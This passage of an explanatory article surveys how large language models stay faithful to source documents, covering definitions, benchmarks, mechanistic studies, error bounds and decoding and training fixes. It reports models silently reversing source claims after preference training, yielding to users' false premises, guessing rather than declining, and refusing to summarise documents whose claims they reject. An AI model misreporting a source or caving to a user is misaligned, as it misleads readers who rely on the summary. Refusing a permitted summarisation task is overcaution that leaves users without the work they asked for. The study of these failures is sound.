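# Keeping large language models faithful to a source: producing, checking and explaining their text

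## What faithfulness to a source means

When people ask a large language model to summarise a report, edit a draft or answer questions from a document, the output should convey the content of a source, which may be a text, a set of data or a draft. Faithfulness is agreement between the output and that source, whereas factuality is agreement between the output and the world. An output can be faithful without being factual, or the reverse, when the source is wrong or incomplete.

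A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It uses the input and the text generated so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, then selects one, appends it and repeats. The probabilities depend on both this text and the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusted. Stored knowledge is what a model can produce from its weights without a document in its input. Because the model uses its input and weights in a single calculation, the finished sentence doesn't show whether a date or name came from the input or the weights.

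A model's stored knowledge can be outdated or incomplete, so developers often supply documents as well. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which Lewis and colleagues introduced in 2020, a search component finds documents relevant to the question and adds them to the model's input before the model answers. Even when those documents contain the right information, the model may still give an answer they don't support.

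### Claims and entailment

A claim is one statement in the output that a reader can judge separately as supported or unsupported. "The bridge is old and carries heavy traffic" contains two claims. Some claims can't be judged until the reader fills in details from the context. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a user who asks about George Harrison's first solo album, then asks how old he was when it came out, and gets the answer "he was 25 years old". The annotator has to fill in who "he" is and which moment the answer refers to, then judge the completed sentence.

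A source entails a claim if a careful reader of the source would have to accept the claim. This is looser than logical proof. *The Seventh PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge* uses a definition that goes back to Dagan and colleagues in 2006, under which a text entails a statement if a person reading the text would typically infer that the statement is most likely true. Rashkin and colleagues test this by putting "according to the source" in front of the claim and asking whether an ordinary reader would agree. If the source gives Harrison's birth date as February 1943 and the album's release as November 1968, the claim that he was 25 when it came out passes, even though the reader has to subtract. Graders have to judge how much arithmetic and background knowledge to allow, which makes some claims hard to grade.

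A claim is faithful to its source if the source entails it. A ten-page report can entail a one-line summary, but not the reverse. Published descriptions sometimes get this direction wrong. *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* (Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris, 2025), for example, describes a text as faithful if it entails its source.

An unsupported claim is one that the source neither states nor implies. Much of the literature calls this a hallucination, but the word is now also used for false statements of any kind. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a passage in which Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, a model answers that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher on summarisation might call this answer a hallucination because it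 departs from the passage, while a researcher on general question answering might accept it because it is true.

Their remedy is to make anyone who uses the word state three things: a reference world *W* that fixes what counts as true, the part of *W* that the model can see, and a policy *P* for settling conflicts between sources of information. A function *T* then assigns each claim *c*, given the input *x*, one of three values:

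*T*<sub>*W,P*</sub>(*x*, *c*) ∈ {true, false, unknown}

An output contains a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false relative to *W*. Faithfulness is the case where *W* is the source and nothing outside may override it, and factuality is the case where *W* is the real world. The match with faithfulness is imperfect because a claim on which the source is silent can be labelled "unknown", which does not count as a hallucination even though the source does not support the claim.

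What a checker needs also depends on the choice of reference. Malin and colleagues point out that checking a summary requires only the source, whereas checking a response to an open question requires a known correct answer.

The field has not settled on its terminology. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) separates factuality from faithfulness roughly as described above, and *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that several overlapping classifications are in use. Malin and colleagues define faithfulness broadly enough to include agreement with the truth as well as with a source. Another survey, *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025), defines a faithfulness error differently, as a failure to follow the user's instructions. A reported faithfulness score therefore means little unless the reader knows which definition was used.

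### The Mill Bridge memo

Suppose an engineer writes in a memo that Mill Bridge opened in 1932 and carries 8,000 vehicles a day. The traffic figure is correct. The date is wrong, because the bridge opened in 1934. Someone gives the memo to a model and asks for a summary. Four claims that might turn up in the output fill the four possible combinations:

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful to the memo** | Mill Bridge carries 8,000 vehicles a day. | Mill Bridge opened in 1932. |
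| **Unfaithful to the memo** | Mill Bridge opened in 1934. | Mill Bridge carries 12,000 vehicles a day. |

A checker who has only the memo should accept 1932 and reject 1934, while a checker who has only a reliable history of the bridge should do the opposite.

Changing the memo's date from 1932 to 1934 without saying so helps a reader who wants to know about the bridge. But it misleads one who wants to know what the engineer wrote, perhaps because a later decision rested on the memo, since that reader would believe the engineer had the date right. An output can serve both readers by reporting that the memo says the bridge opened in 1932 and adding separately that it opened in 1934.

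### Labelling source and correctness separately

A recent benchmark applies a similar two-way division to real model output. In *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs*, Perez (2026) computed a short "spatial brief" for one neighbourhood in each of Chicago, Paris and Hanoi, with figures such as the number of residents, building density and number of restaurants within walking distance of a point. Perez added each brief to the prompts of sixteen configurations of small models with publicly available weights, from 1 to 14 billion parameters, and instructed the models to rely on the brief first, use general knowledge only where the brief lacked information, and never contradict it. Perez asked three questions per city and repeated each sequence ten times.

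Every answer was then split into claims, and each claim was given two labels. The first label recorded whether the claim could have come from the brief alone or brought in outside information, and the second recorded whether it was correct. Perez illustrates the four possible results with an invented passage about an area of Paris. The claim that the area has 8,440 residents is "brief-true". The claim that it has over 90 restaurants is "brief-false", since the brief lists 79. The claim that it lies in the Marais is "recall", because it is correct but absent from the brief. The claim that three metro stations serve it is "hallucination", because the brief has nothing on transit and nothing else supports the number.

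A score for correctness alone would hide much of this. When the models answered without a preliminary reasoning step, 76.0 percent of claims from the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model were brief-true and 14.6 percent were recall, compared with 85.9 and 6.9 percent for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma-4 model. Adding the two categories gives about 91 percent correct claims for Qwen3 and 93 percent for Gemma-4, although Qwen3 drew on outside knowledge about twice as often.

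That last comparison needs some caution because the labels came from an LLM judge, a general language model prompted to grade another model's output. The usual alternative is a detector, a model trained to score whether a source supports a text. The judge agreed with a human annotator on 85.0 percent of 2,203 claims, and the largest group of disagreements was over whether a claim was an inference from the brief or outside knowledge.

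Perez's scheme also differs from the Mill Bridge grid in having no category for claims that are faithful but false, because it treats the brief as correct even where it conflicts with the facts. If the engineer's memo were the brief, 1932 would count as brief-true and 1934 as a hallucination. This rule is reasonable for a test whose figures come from a fixed computation, but it would be a poor one for a source that may contain mistakes.

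The third question about each city contained a false premise that the brief contradicted. In Chicago, the user praised the easy walk to supermarkets, though the brief listed none. The first two answers from the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 model correctly stated that the brief listed no supermarket, but its third answer accepted the user's claim in eight of ten runs. Models of this size can evidently read a source correctly and still depart from it when a user contradicts it.

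### Contradicting, adding and leaving out

An older division sorts unsupported claims by how they depart from the source. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) called an error intrinsic if the system misused information in the document and extrinsic if it added information from elsewhere. One system summarising an article about the London mayoral race made an intrinsic error by describing the candidate Sadiq Khan as a former mayor. The article mentions both Khan and the office of mayor, but the system combined them wrongly. Another system made an extrinsic error by giving the candidate Zac Goldsmith the first name Nigel, which appears nowhere in the article.

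Liu and colleagues trace a later version of the distinction to a 2023 survey by Ji and colleagues. In this version, an intrinsic error contradicts the source and an extrinsic one cannot be verified from it. "Mill Bridge opened in 1934" is intrinsic in the later version because it contradicts the memo, but extrinsic in the earlier one because the number 1934 appears nowhere in the memo. The later version is easier to apply because a reader can see whether a claim conflicts with the source but usually cannot see where the model got its material.

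Maynez and colleagues had three annotators mark one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles, written by four systems of the time and by the BBC's journalists. Between 73 and 79 percent of the systems' summaries contained wording that all three annotators marked as unsupported. Added information was far more common than misused information from the article, and over 90 percent of the additions were wrong. Those rates are now out of date, but the journalists' result is still relevant. Of their summaries, 77 percent also contained unsupported material, because they had written them as introductions to the articles and included facts that the articles did not repeat. These additions were presumably true. Maynez and colleagues concluded that a summary may draw on background knowledge if the result is accurate, though they acknowledged that researchers had reached no consensus on this. An unmarked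 addition, even a true one, is a defect for a reader who must know what the source contains.

Some departures from a source involve no false or added claim. Suppose the Mill Bridge memo also describes cracks in one pier as "probably superficial". A summary might leave the cracks out, or call them superficial and drop "probably". It might also open with the cracks and spend half its length on them, so that a routine memo reads like a warning.

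Checking claim by claim catches only some of this. A checker can catch the dropped "probably" if it treats "the cracks are superficial" and "the cracks are probably superficial" as different claims, as Liu and colleagues recommend. It misses omission and changed emphasis, because the memo supports every claim that remains. Maynez and colleagues found the same weakness when they considered scoring summaries by entailment. A document always entails its own first sentence, so a system could score perfectly by copying only that sentence.

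In Perez's Hanoi case, models misrepresented a brief by dropping a qualifier. The notes supplied with the brief warned that resident counts *can* be low in commercial districts, even busy ones. For the Hanoi neighbourhood, the brief recorded about 40,500 residents per square kilometre, the highest density of the three cities. When the user asserted that hardly anyone lived there, models turned the general warning into a statement about this neighbourhood and attributed it to the brief.

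### What the writer wrote and what the writer meant

So far the source has been something on the page. But a person who asks a model to edit a draft often wants it to preserve their intended meaning, which the draft expresses imperfectly. Suppose the engineer writes, "We should not close the bridge because of the festival," and a model changes this to "Because of the festival, we should keep the bridge open." The draft allows that reading. If the engineer meant only that a festival is too weak a reason for a closure, the edit has changed the point, and nobody could be sure of that just by comparing the two sentences.

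The test that Rashkin and colleagues devised does not address this problem. They assume a generic speaker and hearer who know nothing about each other beyond the text, so the test measures what an ordinary reader would take from the words. That assumption lets different annotators repeat the test and compare results. Annotators have no such shared reference for a writer's intended meaning. The tester has to ask the writer, who may answer differently after seeing the edit, and a writer who could state the meaning exactly would probably have put it in the draft.

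### Three questions about an output

Someone deciding whether to rely on a model's output can ask whether its claims follow from the source, whether they are true, and whether the reason the model gives matches what produced the answer. The third question applies to self-explanation, a model's account of why it gave an answer, and to the chain of thought, the reasoning text that many models write before answering. Explanation faithfulness means that such an explanation matches what produced the answer. It is separate from faithfulness to a source and needs its own tests.

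The third question also applies to citations. Citation support means that the cited document backs the claim, while citation reliance means that the model used the document to produce it. There is support without reliance when a model generates a sentence from stored knowledge and attaches a document that happens to agree with it. Perez's "brief-true" label doesn't establish reliance either, since it marks a claim that could have come from the brief but that the model might have produced without it.

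The Mill Bridge example shows that the answers can vary independently. The claim that the bridge opened in 1932 follows from the memo but is false, because the bridge opened in 1934. Suppose a model outputs the figure of 8,000 vehicles a day and gives the memo as its reason, but would have produced the same figure from stored knowledge if the memo's second fact had been deleted. The claim is faithful and true, but the explanation is wrong or at best incomplete. Another model might output 1934 and explain that it replaced the memo's date with one from its training. If that is what happened, the explanation is accurate and the date is correct, but the model has failed to summarise the memo because the date does not follow from it.

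## Why models depart from their sources, and what theory says can be avoided

Suppose a model is summarising the Mill Bridge memo and has generated the words "Mill Bridge opened in". The memo makes 1932 a likely continuation, but if the training texts included a reliable history of the bridge, the weights make 1934 likely too. Nothing in the design of a standard language model makes the source override the weights. An instruction to follow the memo is just more input text, so it changes the probabilities but doesn't guarantee that the model will write 1932.

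Researchers call this a knowledge conflict. A model can also make unsupported claims without such a conflict, when the source omits some information, the weights hold nothing reliable about it, and the model generates something plausible anyway.

### Copying from the input and recalling from the weights

Most large language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers. For each token, the model keeps a running list of numbers, called the residual stream, and every layer adds to it. Attention heads add information from earlier tokens, including those of the source. Some of them, known as copying heads, carry the content of earlier tokens forward so that the model can repeat it. Feed-forward networks transform the numbers at the current position, and earlier research found that they store much of what a model learned in training.

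In *ReDeEP*, Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024) studied how attention heads and feed-forward networks behave when a model makes unsupported claims despite having a correct and relevant document. They used Llama-2-7B-chat, a small, now old model, and RAGTruth, a collection of responses in which people had marked the unsupported ones. For each attention head, they took the 10 percent of source tokens that received the most attention and measured how closely their internal representations resembled that of the token the model was generating. A high score suggests that the model is using the source. For each feed-forward network, they converted the residual stream into next-token probabilities just before and after the network and measured how much the probabilities changed. A large change suggests that the model is using stored knowledge.

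Of the model's 1,024 attention heads, 1,006 had higher average scores for source use when the response was supported. The heads most strongly linked to unsupported claims tended to be copying heads, though the correlations were moderate (0.41 and 0.46). Feed-forward networks in the later layers changed the probabilities more when the response was unsupported. Further analysis suggested that the attention heads usually attended to the right material and that the model lost it later in the calculation.

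To test for causation, Sun and colleagues added noise to the copying heads and, separately, amplified the later feed-forward networks. Both changes reduced the probability of the supported responses more than the same changes to other heads and networks did. These parts therefore matter for reproducing a source. The test provides less direct evidence about what causes unsupported claims, because it measured only supported responses. The scores are also approximate, since a feed-forward network that changes the probabilities may be processing the source as well as recalling a fact.

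Combining the two scores can help detect unsupported responses. Given one supported and one unsupported response from RAGTruth, a combined score ranked them correctly about 75 percent of the time for the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model and 82 percent for the 13-billion-parameter version. Chance would give 50 percent, and the best competing methods reached 73 and 81 percent. Such internal signals carry some information about whether a model used its source, but in these models they left many errors undetected.

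### FAITHCONFLICT

Sun and colleagues did not vary what the source claimed, so their results can't show how much a conflict with stored knowledge matters. To measure this, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, built FAITHCONFLICT, a dataset of 940 pairs of documents, averaging 264 words each. Both documents in a pair use the same template, in the style of an institutional report, and differ only in the central claim, which they present as the conclusion of a large study. One version might state that infants should sleep on their backs, which agrees with what models have learned, and the other that they should sleep on their stomachs. If a model summarises the first correctly, it can do the task, so a failure on the second must come from the claim.

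Safety-related claims, including health misinformation and social stereotypes, make up 386 of the pairs. Another 248 concern mathematics and plain facts, such as the value of an integral. The remaining 306 concern contested questions, such as whether brain activity fully explains consciousness. The researchers expected models to have no firm stored answers to these questions.

The researchers asked 22 checkpoints (released models and saved intermediate versions) for a one-sentence summary of every document. An LLM judge then sorted the summaries into eight categories. A summary counted as faithful if it reported the claim unchanged, or if it reported the claim and added a clearly separate disclaimer. The unfaithful categories were hedging, loaded wording such as "falsely claimed", an appended correction, treating the document as fiction or satire, refusal, and silent reversal, in which the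 summary attributes the opposite claim to the source. The main measure is the difference between two rates:

gap = % faithful when the claim agrees with stored knowledge − % faithful when it conflicts

| Model | Claim agrees (% faithful) | Claim conflicts (% faithful) | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 97.1 | 89.9 | 7.2 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 95.7 | 69.6 | 26.1 |
| Tulu-3 70B before preference training | 97.1 | 92.9 | 4.2 |
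| Tulu-3 70B after preference training | 96.7 | 65.5 | 31.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 99.0 | 83.2 | 15.8 |
| GPT-4o | 99.1 | 78.6 | 20.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.0 | 66.7 | 32.3 |

All 22 checkpoints had a positive gap, ranging from 3.8 to 32.3 points. The average was 30.7 points for safety-related claims, 16.8 for mathematics and facts, and −0.4 for contested matters. The near-zero average for contested matters is good evidence that the departures depend on the model having a firm answer in its weights. Within each of the five families of openly available models, the larger finished model had the larger gap. Zahraei and colleagues conclude that better models are less faithful, but the pattern is less consistent across families, since GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 both had smaller gaps than the 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

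Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap, but most of its departures were visible to the reader. On safety-related documents with conflicting claims, it refused 46.6 percent of the time and silently reversed the claim only 1.3 percent of the time. On mathematical and factual documents, it most often departed from the source by appending a correction.

The results for Tulu-3 70B are more worrying. Its developers first trained it to imitate example answers, then used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers with one marked as better. During DPO, the gap rose from 4.2 to 31.2 points. On safety-related documents with conflicting claims, faithful summaries fell from 90.9 to 36.3 percent, while silent reversals, which state the opposite of the source with no sign of a change, rose from 6.2 to 46.9 percent. Hedging, which might have alerted a reader, rose only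 from 2.3 to 4.9 percent.

Zahraei and colleagues suspect that the preference data label faithful summaries of objectionable documents as the worse answer. They trained versions of an 8-billion-parameter model with and without safety examples. After preference training, the version without them was 7.5 points more faithful on safety-related documents, but the overall gap narrowed only from 21.8 to 20.2, so most of the gap has some other cause. In a separate run, they rebuilt the preference pairs so that the faithful summary was the better answer, which cut the gap from 21.6 to 10.7. The choice of preference data therefore matters, though the experiments don't separate its effect from that of the DPO algorithm.

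Changing the prompt had mixed results. An instruction to report only what the document states, without adding knowledge or opinion, raised GPT-4o's faithfulness on conflicting claims from 78.6 to 96.1 percent. The same instruction lowered Gemma-3 12B's faithfulness from 86.7 to 80.1 percent. The researchers attribute this drop to the instruction's ban on separate disclaimers, which had counted as faithful. Asking Llama-3.1 70B to reason before summarising widened its gap from 26.1 to 40.7 points.

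The study also examined the internal activity of Gemma-3 27B. At one layer, the activity for agreeing and conflicting versions of a document differed mostly along a single direction, meaning one weighted combination of the model's internal numbers. One end of this direction was associated with words that attribute a statement to a source, and the other with words that object to it. Removing the activity along this direction restored a faithful summary in 11 of 12 unfaithful cases. This suggests that, besides recalling particular facts, the model has a general switch from reporting to objecting, but the test used only 30 documents. It is unclear how this direction relates to the copying heads in Llama-2.

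### What counts as faithful, and how far the result extends

It may be undesirable for a model to repeat a dangerous falsehood without comment. A parent who reads that a large study confirmed that stomach sleeping is safe might act on it. Zahraei and colleagues reply that their measure already allows the model to report the claim and disagree in a separate disclaimer. They also limit their criticism to cases where the model is asked to report a source, and accept that it should intervene when someone asks what to do. This is a good answer in principle, and it matches the suggestion that a summary of the Mill Bridge memo should report 1932 and add 1934 separately.

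The judge's instructions make faithfulness depend on small differences in wording. They allow a bracketed note that the claim contradicts standard theory as a disclaimer, but treat the summary as unfaithful if a following sentence begins "However, the correct value". They also treat "according to the document" as hedging, although Rashkin and colleagues use almost the same phrase to test whether a source supports a claim. Some of the reported gap may therefore come from summaries that most readers would consider accurate, though the silent reversals are unfaithful on any reasonable definition.

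The silent reversals may, however, depend on the artificial documents. When seven models summarised 328 real Reddit posts containing health misinformation, only 2 of 4,592 responses silently reversed the claim. Under the plain prompt, 37.2 to 45.7 percent of each model's summaries were unfaithful, mostly because of hedging, the category whose definition is most debatable. The posts were short and informal, whereas the templates present every claim as firmly established. Reversal is a greater concern when summarising official-looking reports than forum posts, but the rates from the templates may not apply to ordinary documents.

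In a sample of 100 outputs, the LLM judge always agreed with the majority of five human annotators on whether the output was faithful. The annotators used the same definitions as the judge, so this agreement is evidence that the judge was consistent, but the definitions could still be disputed. The study is a preprint and used one output per document and prompt.

### Lower bounds on errors of recall

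In FAITHCONFLICT, the problem arises because the model's weights hold a firm answer. The main theoretical results instead concern facts that the training data did not settle. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, consider statements about who ate a tuna sandwich at which restaurant last Tuesday. A model cannot use a rule to work out whether such a statement is true, so it can only know the ones in its training data.

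Their result applies to calibrated models. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30 percent of the days given a 30 percent chance of rain. A language model is calibrated, in their sense, if the pieces of information it generates with a given probability occur at about that rate in natural text. Training a model to predict text pushes it towards calibration.

Suppose the training data consist of a million documents, each stating one arbitrary fact, and 200,000 of these facts appear exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate implies that about 20 percent of new documents will state facts absent from the training data. A calibrated model must therefore assign about 20 percent of its probability to statements absent from that data. It has no basis for distinguishing the true ones from the false ones, which vastly outnumber them, so nearly all of that probability goes to falsehoods.

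The formal bound assumes that no unseen statement is much more likely to occur than the average one. For *n* training documents, it holds with at least 99 percent probability:

rate of false statements ≥ (facts seen once ÷ *n*) − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7/√*n*

In the example, the last term is 0.007. If the model is perfectly calibrated and the ratio of facts to possible falsehoods is negligible, at least 19.3 percent of its statements will be false. The bound gives no reason to expect errors about facts that appear many times in training, or about arithmetic, which follows rules. Kalai and Vempala also say that their result does not make hallucination inevitable, because further training can reduce falsehoods by making the model less calibrated.

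Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extend the result to models that receive a prompt and may answer "I don't know". They compare generating an output with the apparently easier task of judging whether an output is valid. Any language model can do the second task if one counts an output as valid whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. In the simplest case, without prompts, they show that:

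generation error ≥ 2 × judging error − (valid outputs ÷ erroneous outputs) − *δ*

Here *δ* measures miscalibration. Birthdays illustrate the inequality well because each person has one correct date and 364 wrong ones. If 20 percent of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a model that has only learned to predict text should get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave a different wrong date each time.

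A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, and neither does one that only repeats an error-free training text. The bound does not apply to these models because they are poor predictors of text in general. A more useful model would answer some questions and decline others, but common tests discourage this. Most award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10 percent chance of being right has an expected score of 0.1, while declining scores zero, so developers who optimise for these tests will favour models that guess.

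Kalai and colleagues therefore want to change the scoring of the main tests, since adding a few special tests for hallucination would leave the incentive to guess in place. If a right answer gained one point and a wrong answer lost one, for example, guessing would raise the expected score only when the chance of being right was above one half. This account of the incentives is plausible, but it does not show how much of any particular model's error rate they explain.

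### An argument from computability

Xu and colleagues drew on the theory of what computers can calculate to argue in 2024 that a language model used as a general problem solver must sometimes be wrong. Using a construction called diagonalisation, they list all possible models as *M*<sub>1</sub>, *M*<sub>2</sub> and so on, and all possible questions as *q*<sub>1</sub>, *q*<sub>2</sub> and so on. They then define the correct answer to *q*<sub>1</sub> as something other than *M*<sub>1</sub>'s answer, the correct answer to *q*<sub>2</sub> as something other than *M*<sub>2</sub>'s answer, and so on. Every model is therefore wrong about at least one question.

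The construction shows that an error exists, but not how often a user would meet it. Suppose each question has a fixed probability of being asked. These probabilities add up to one, so for any small number *ε* there is some length beyond which all longer questions together have a probability below *ε*. Only finitely many questions remain, and a table could in principle hold the correct answer to each. A system that used this table would be wrong with probability below *ε*. Nobody could build such a table for ordinary language, but the argument shows that the error rate in use can be negligible even if some error is unavoidable.

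The argument also assumes that a model must answer every question. If the model replies "I don't know", the construction can still make some other answer the correct one, but the model has not made a false claim.

### When the source is in the input

Neither line of argument shows that a model must misreport a document in its input. Kalai and Vempala write that they see no clear statistical reason for such errors, because a system that can check its output against the source can discard whatever fails. This is consistent with the later paper, which claims to cover models that search for documents, because its bound forces a high error rate only where valid and invalid outputs are hard to tell apart. A model cannot judge an unfamiliar birthday from its weights alone, but it can do so easily when a document in the input gives the date. If the search finds nothing relevant, the model must rely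 on recall and the bound applies again.

A model can give a wrong answer even when the answer is easy to check. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials it answered 2 or 3, although the correct answer is 1 and can be found from the word in the question alone.

A system can rule out invented text if it returns only exact passages from the source or declines to answer. Ordinary software has to do the copying, because asking a model for an exact passage does not guarantee one. Zahraei and colleagues asked models to extract each document's main conclusion in the document's own language. Most of the openly available models had their smallest gaps on this task, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a gap of 45.4 points, the largest in the study.

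A system can copy its source exactly and still mislead. Suppose the Mill Bridge memo reads, "The cracks are probably superficial, but nobody has yet inspected the base of the pier." A system that returns only the first half quotes the memo accurately but omits the reason for concern. Copying still requires choosing a passage, and the theorems don't cover whether that choice is fair. A system can also stay safe by declining to answer, but it becomes useless if it declines too often.

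Most people who ask for a summary or an edit want more than quotations, so the model has to write new wording. Paraphrasing can change the strength of a claim, as when "probably superficial" becomes "minor". Shortening can remove a condition that the claim needed. Inference adds claims that the source never states, which may or may not follow from it. If the source says Mill Bridge carries 8,000 vehicles a day, a model might calculate that it carries about 2.9 million a year. That follows if 8,000 is an average over the whole year, but not if the engineer counted vehicles on a busy weekday in June.

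No known theorem shows that errors of these kinds are unavoidable, but discarding them requires a checker that can recognise them. Inferences are especially hard to check, and most disagreements between Perez's LLM judge and human annotator were about them.

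## Producing text that keeps to the source

Users and developers can prevent some unsupported claims before anyone checks the text. Any user can instruct the model to keep to the source. Developers who can read a model's token probabilities can favour the tokens that the source makes more likely, and those who can change its weights can train it to follow sources. In the strictest method, ordinary software copies words or numbers from the source, and the model only chooses what to copy and where to put it.

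### Instructions and permission to decline

For the Mill Bridge memo, a user might tell the model to report only what the memo states, even if it seems wrong, and to reply "The memo does not say" when the memo gives no answer. The user might also tell it to put any correction in a separate note, because banning all added comment can backfire, as it did for Gemma-3 12B in the tests by Zahraei and colleagues.

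Earlier tests of prompts had mixed results. In *Context-DPO*, Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024) altered facts in short passages and asked questions that depended on the altered facts. One passage, for example, described the English footballer Bobby Moore as American. A faithful answer repeats the altered fact. They compared a plain question with two prompts from Zhou and colleagues (2023). One asks for an answer based on the given text. The other presents the passage as something a person said, asks for the answer in that person's opinion, and adds an instruction to read the passage. For single-fact questions, the table gives the percentage of answers that repeated the altered fact without denying it or adding the true one.

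| Model | Plain question | "Based on the given text" | Opinion and instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 61.5 | 72.0 | 77.3 |
| Llama-3 8B | 35.8 | 25.7 | 32.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 39.3 | 44.4 | 60.3 |
| Qwen2 7B | 24.0 | 38.3 | 58.0 |

Both prompts made three of the models more faithful and Llama-3 8B less so. On a second set of questions, the "given text" prompt raised the share of Llama-3's responses that contained the passage's answer from 60.7 to 86.3 percent, but this doesn't establish that the model became more faithful. The test counted a response even if it also named the original answer. Since 55.9 percent of responses named the original answer, at least 42 percent named both. Some of these may have acceptably reported the passage's answer and added a correction, while others may have rejected the passage, and the score doesn't separate the two. The models are now old, but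 anyone relying on an instruction still needs to test it on the model they use.

Allowing a model to decline is useful when the source doesn't contain the answer, though the model may still guess, as DeepSeek-V3 did with Kalai's birthday. People also disagree about when declining is right. In *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness*, Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025) show two answers to the question "What do Greeks say when they break plates?" The relevant passage described a television comedy in which a character breaks plates and shouts "Opa!" One model replied that the passages did not mention what Greeks say. The researchers marked this as wrong and preferred an answer that inferred a Greek custom from the comedy. A user who needs to know what the source supports might prefer the first answer, so the instruction should specify how much inference is allowed.

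### Context-aware decoding

An instruction affects the token probabilities only indirectly. Context-aware decoding, which Shi, Han and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Trusting Your Evidence*, changes them by calculation. For each new token, the system runs the model twice, once with the source in the input and once without it. It then gives every candidate token a score:

score = (1 + *a*) log *p*(token with source) − *a* log *p*(token without source)

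The developer chooses how strong the adjustment is by setting *a*. Exponentiating the scores and dividing each result by the sum of the results turns them back into probabilities. When *a* is 0, this gives ordinary decoding.

Suppose the model has generated "Mill Bridge opened in" and has only two candidates for the year. With the memo in the input, 1932 has a probability of 0.45 and 1934 has 0.55, so the model would more often contradict the memo. Without the memo, the probabilities are 0.05 and 0.95. At *a* = 1, exponentiating the score amounts to squaring the probability with the source and dividing by the probability without it:

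1932: 0.45² ÷ 0.05 = 4.05

1934: 0.55² ÷ 0.95 ≈ 0.32

The new probability of 1932 is 4.05 ÷ (4.05 + 0.32), or about 0.93. The method raises the probability of 1932 because the memo made it nine times as likely and 1934 less likely. A weaker adjustment, *a* = 0.5, would give 1932 a probability of about 0.76.

Shi and colleagues tested the method on questions where a random name had replaced the answer in the source document. At *a* = 1, the share of answers matching the altered document rose from 9.6 to 37.7 percent for LLaMA 30B, which had not been trained to follow instructions, but only from 73.0 to 77.1 percent for FLAN-T5 11B, which had. For summaries of news articles at *a* = 0.5, an automatic score for factual consistency also rose more for LLaMA (from 76.8 to 87.8) than for FLAN-T5 (from 90.4 to 93.1). Most models in use today have been trained to follow instructions, so their gains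 would probably be closer to FLAN-T5's.

On questions with unaltered documents, FLAN-T5 11B's score fell from 85.5 to 82.5 percent. Shi and colleagues attribute this to the model having been trained on the same questions. Later work points to the more general problem that a fixed value of *a* can overcorrect when the source and the model's stored knowledge agree.

If the source leaves the probabilities unchanged, the formula does too. But a source can support the expected answer and still make a wrong one more likely. Suppose the memo correctly gave 1934 as the opening year and also mentioned a repair in 1951. Without the memo, 1934 has a probability of 0.98 and 1951 has 0.02. With it, they have 0.85 and 0.15, because 1951 now appears in the input. Ordinary decoding would usually produce 1934. At *a* = 1, however, the formula raises 1951 to about 0.60, because the memo made it more than seven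 times as likely. At *a* = 0.5, 1934 would remain the more likely answer, at about 0.66.

*AdaCAD* (2024) adjusts the strength of the contrast for each token according to how much the predictions with and without the source differ. In its experiments, uniform contrast helped where conflict was strong but generally hurt performance otherwise. *CoCoA* (2025) points out that a fixed strength can also be too weak for subtle conflicts, and it combines several measures of disagreement and confidence. When the two predictions nearly agree, *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (2026) uses the one without the source if the model strongly favours one token, and the one with the source otherwise.

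These methods mostly assume that the source deserves more weight than stored knowledge. *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* (2026) challenges that assumption and puts several methods into one formula, which in logarithms is:

score = *t* log *p*(token with source) + (1 − *t*) log *p*(token without source)

Ordinary decoding has *t* = 1, and context-aware decoding at *a* = 1 has *t* = 2. A value of *t* below 1 moves the output towards stored knowledge, which could help when a retrieved document is wrong or irrelevant. But in a summary of the Mill Bridge memo, it could replace the engineer's date with 1934.

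Running the model twice per token also doubles the computation, as *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) notes. The developer needs access to the scores behind the token probabilities, which many companies do not fully expose to customers. *Context-Fidelity Boosting* (2026) instead adds a bonus to tokens that the source supports, but this method needs the same access and still slows generation.

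### Training with preference pairs

Preference training made Tulu-3 less faithful, but it can make models more faithful if developers choose suitable pairs of answers. For each altered passage, Bi and colleagues built a faithful answer, with reasoning based on the passage, and a "stubborn" one, with reasoning based on the real facts. They then used direct preference optimisation to make the faithful answer more likely relative to the stubborn one. On single-fact questions, the share of faithful answers rose from 24.0 to 74.3 percent for Qwen2 7B and from 35.8 to 69.7 percent for Llama-3 8B.

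Training on the faithful answers alone barely helped, bringing the two models to 24.8 and 36.9 percent, so the comparison with a stubborn answer seems to have been essential. On TruthfulQA, a test of factual knowledge without a source, the preference-trained models' scores changed by little more than two points at most, so the method largely preserved their accuracy when they had no document to follow. Bi and colleagues acknowledge that they had not extensively tested the method in ordinary retrieval-augmented generation.

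Si and colleagues tested whether the gain carries over to other tasks and compared it with the gain from their own training method, CANOE. The table's figures are all for Llama-3 8B. Question scores are the percentage of correct answers, and scores for summaries, simplified texts and long answers are the percentage in which a detector found no unsupported statement.

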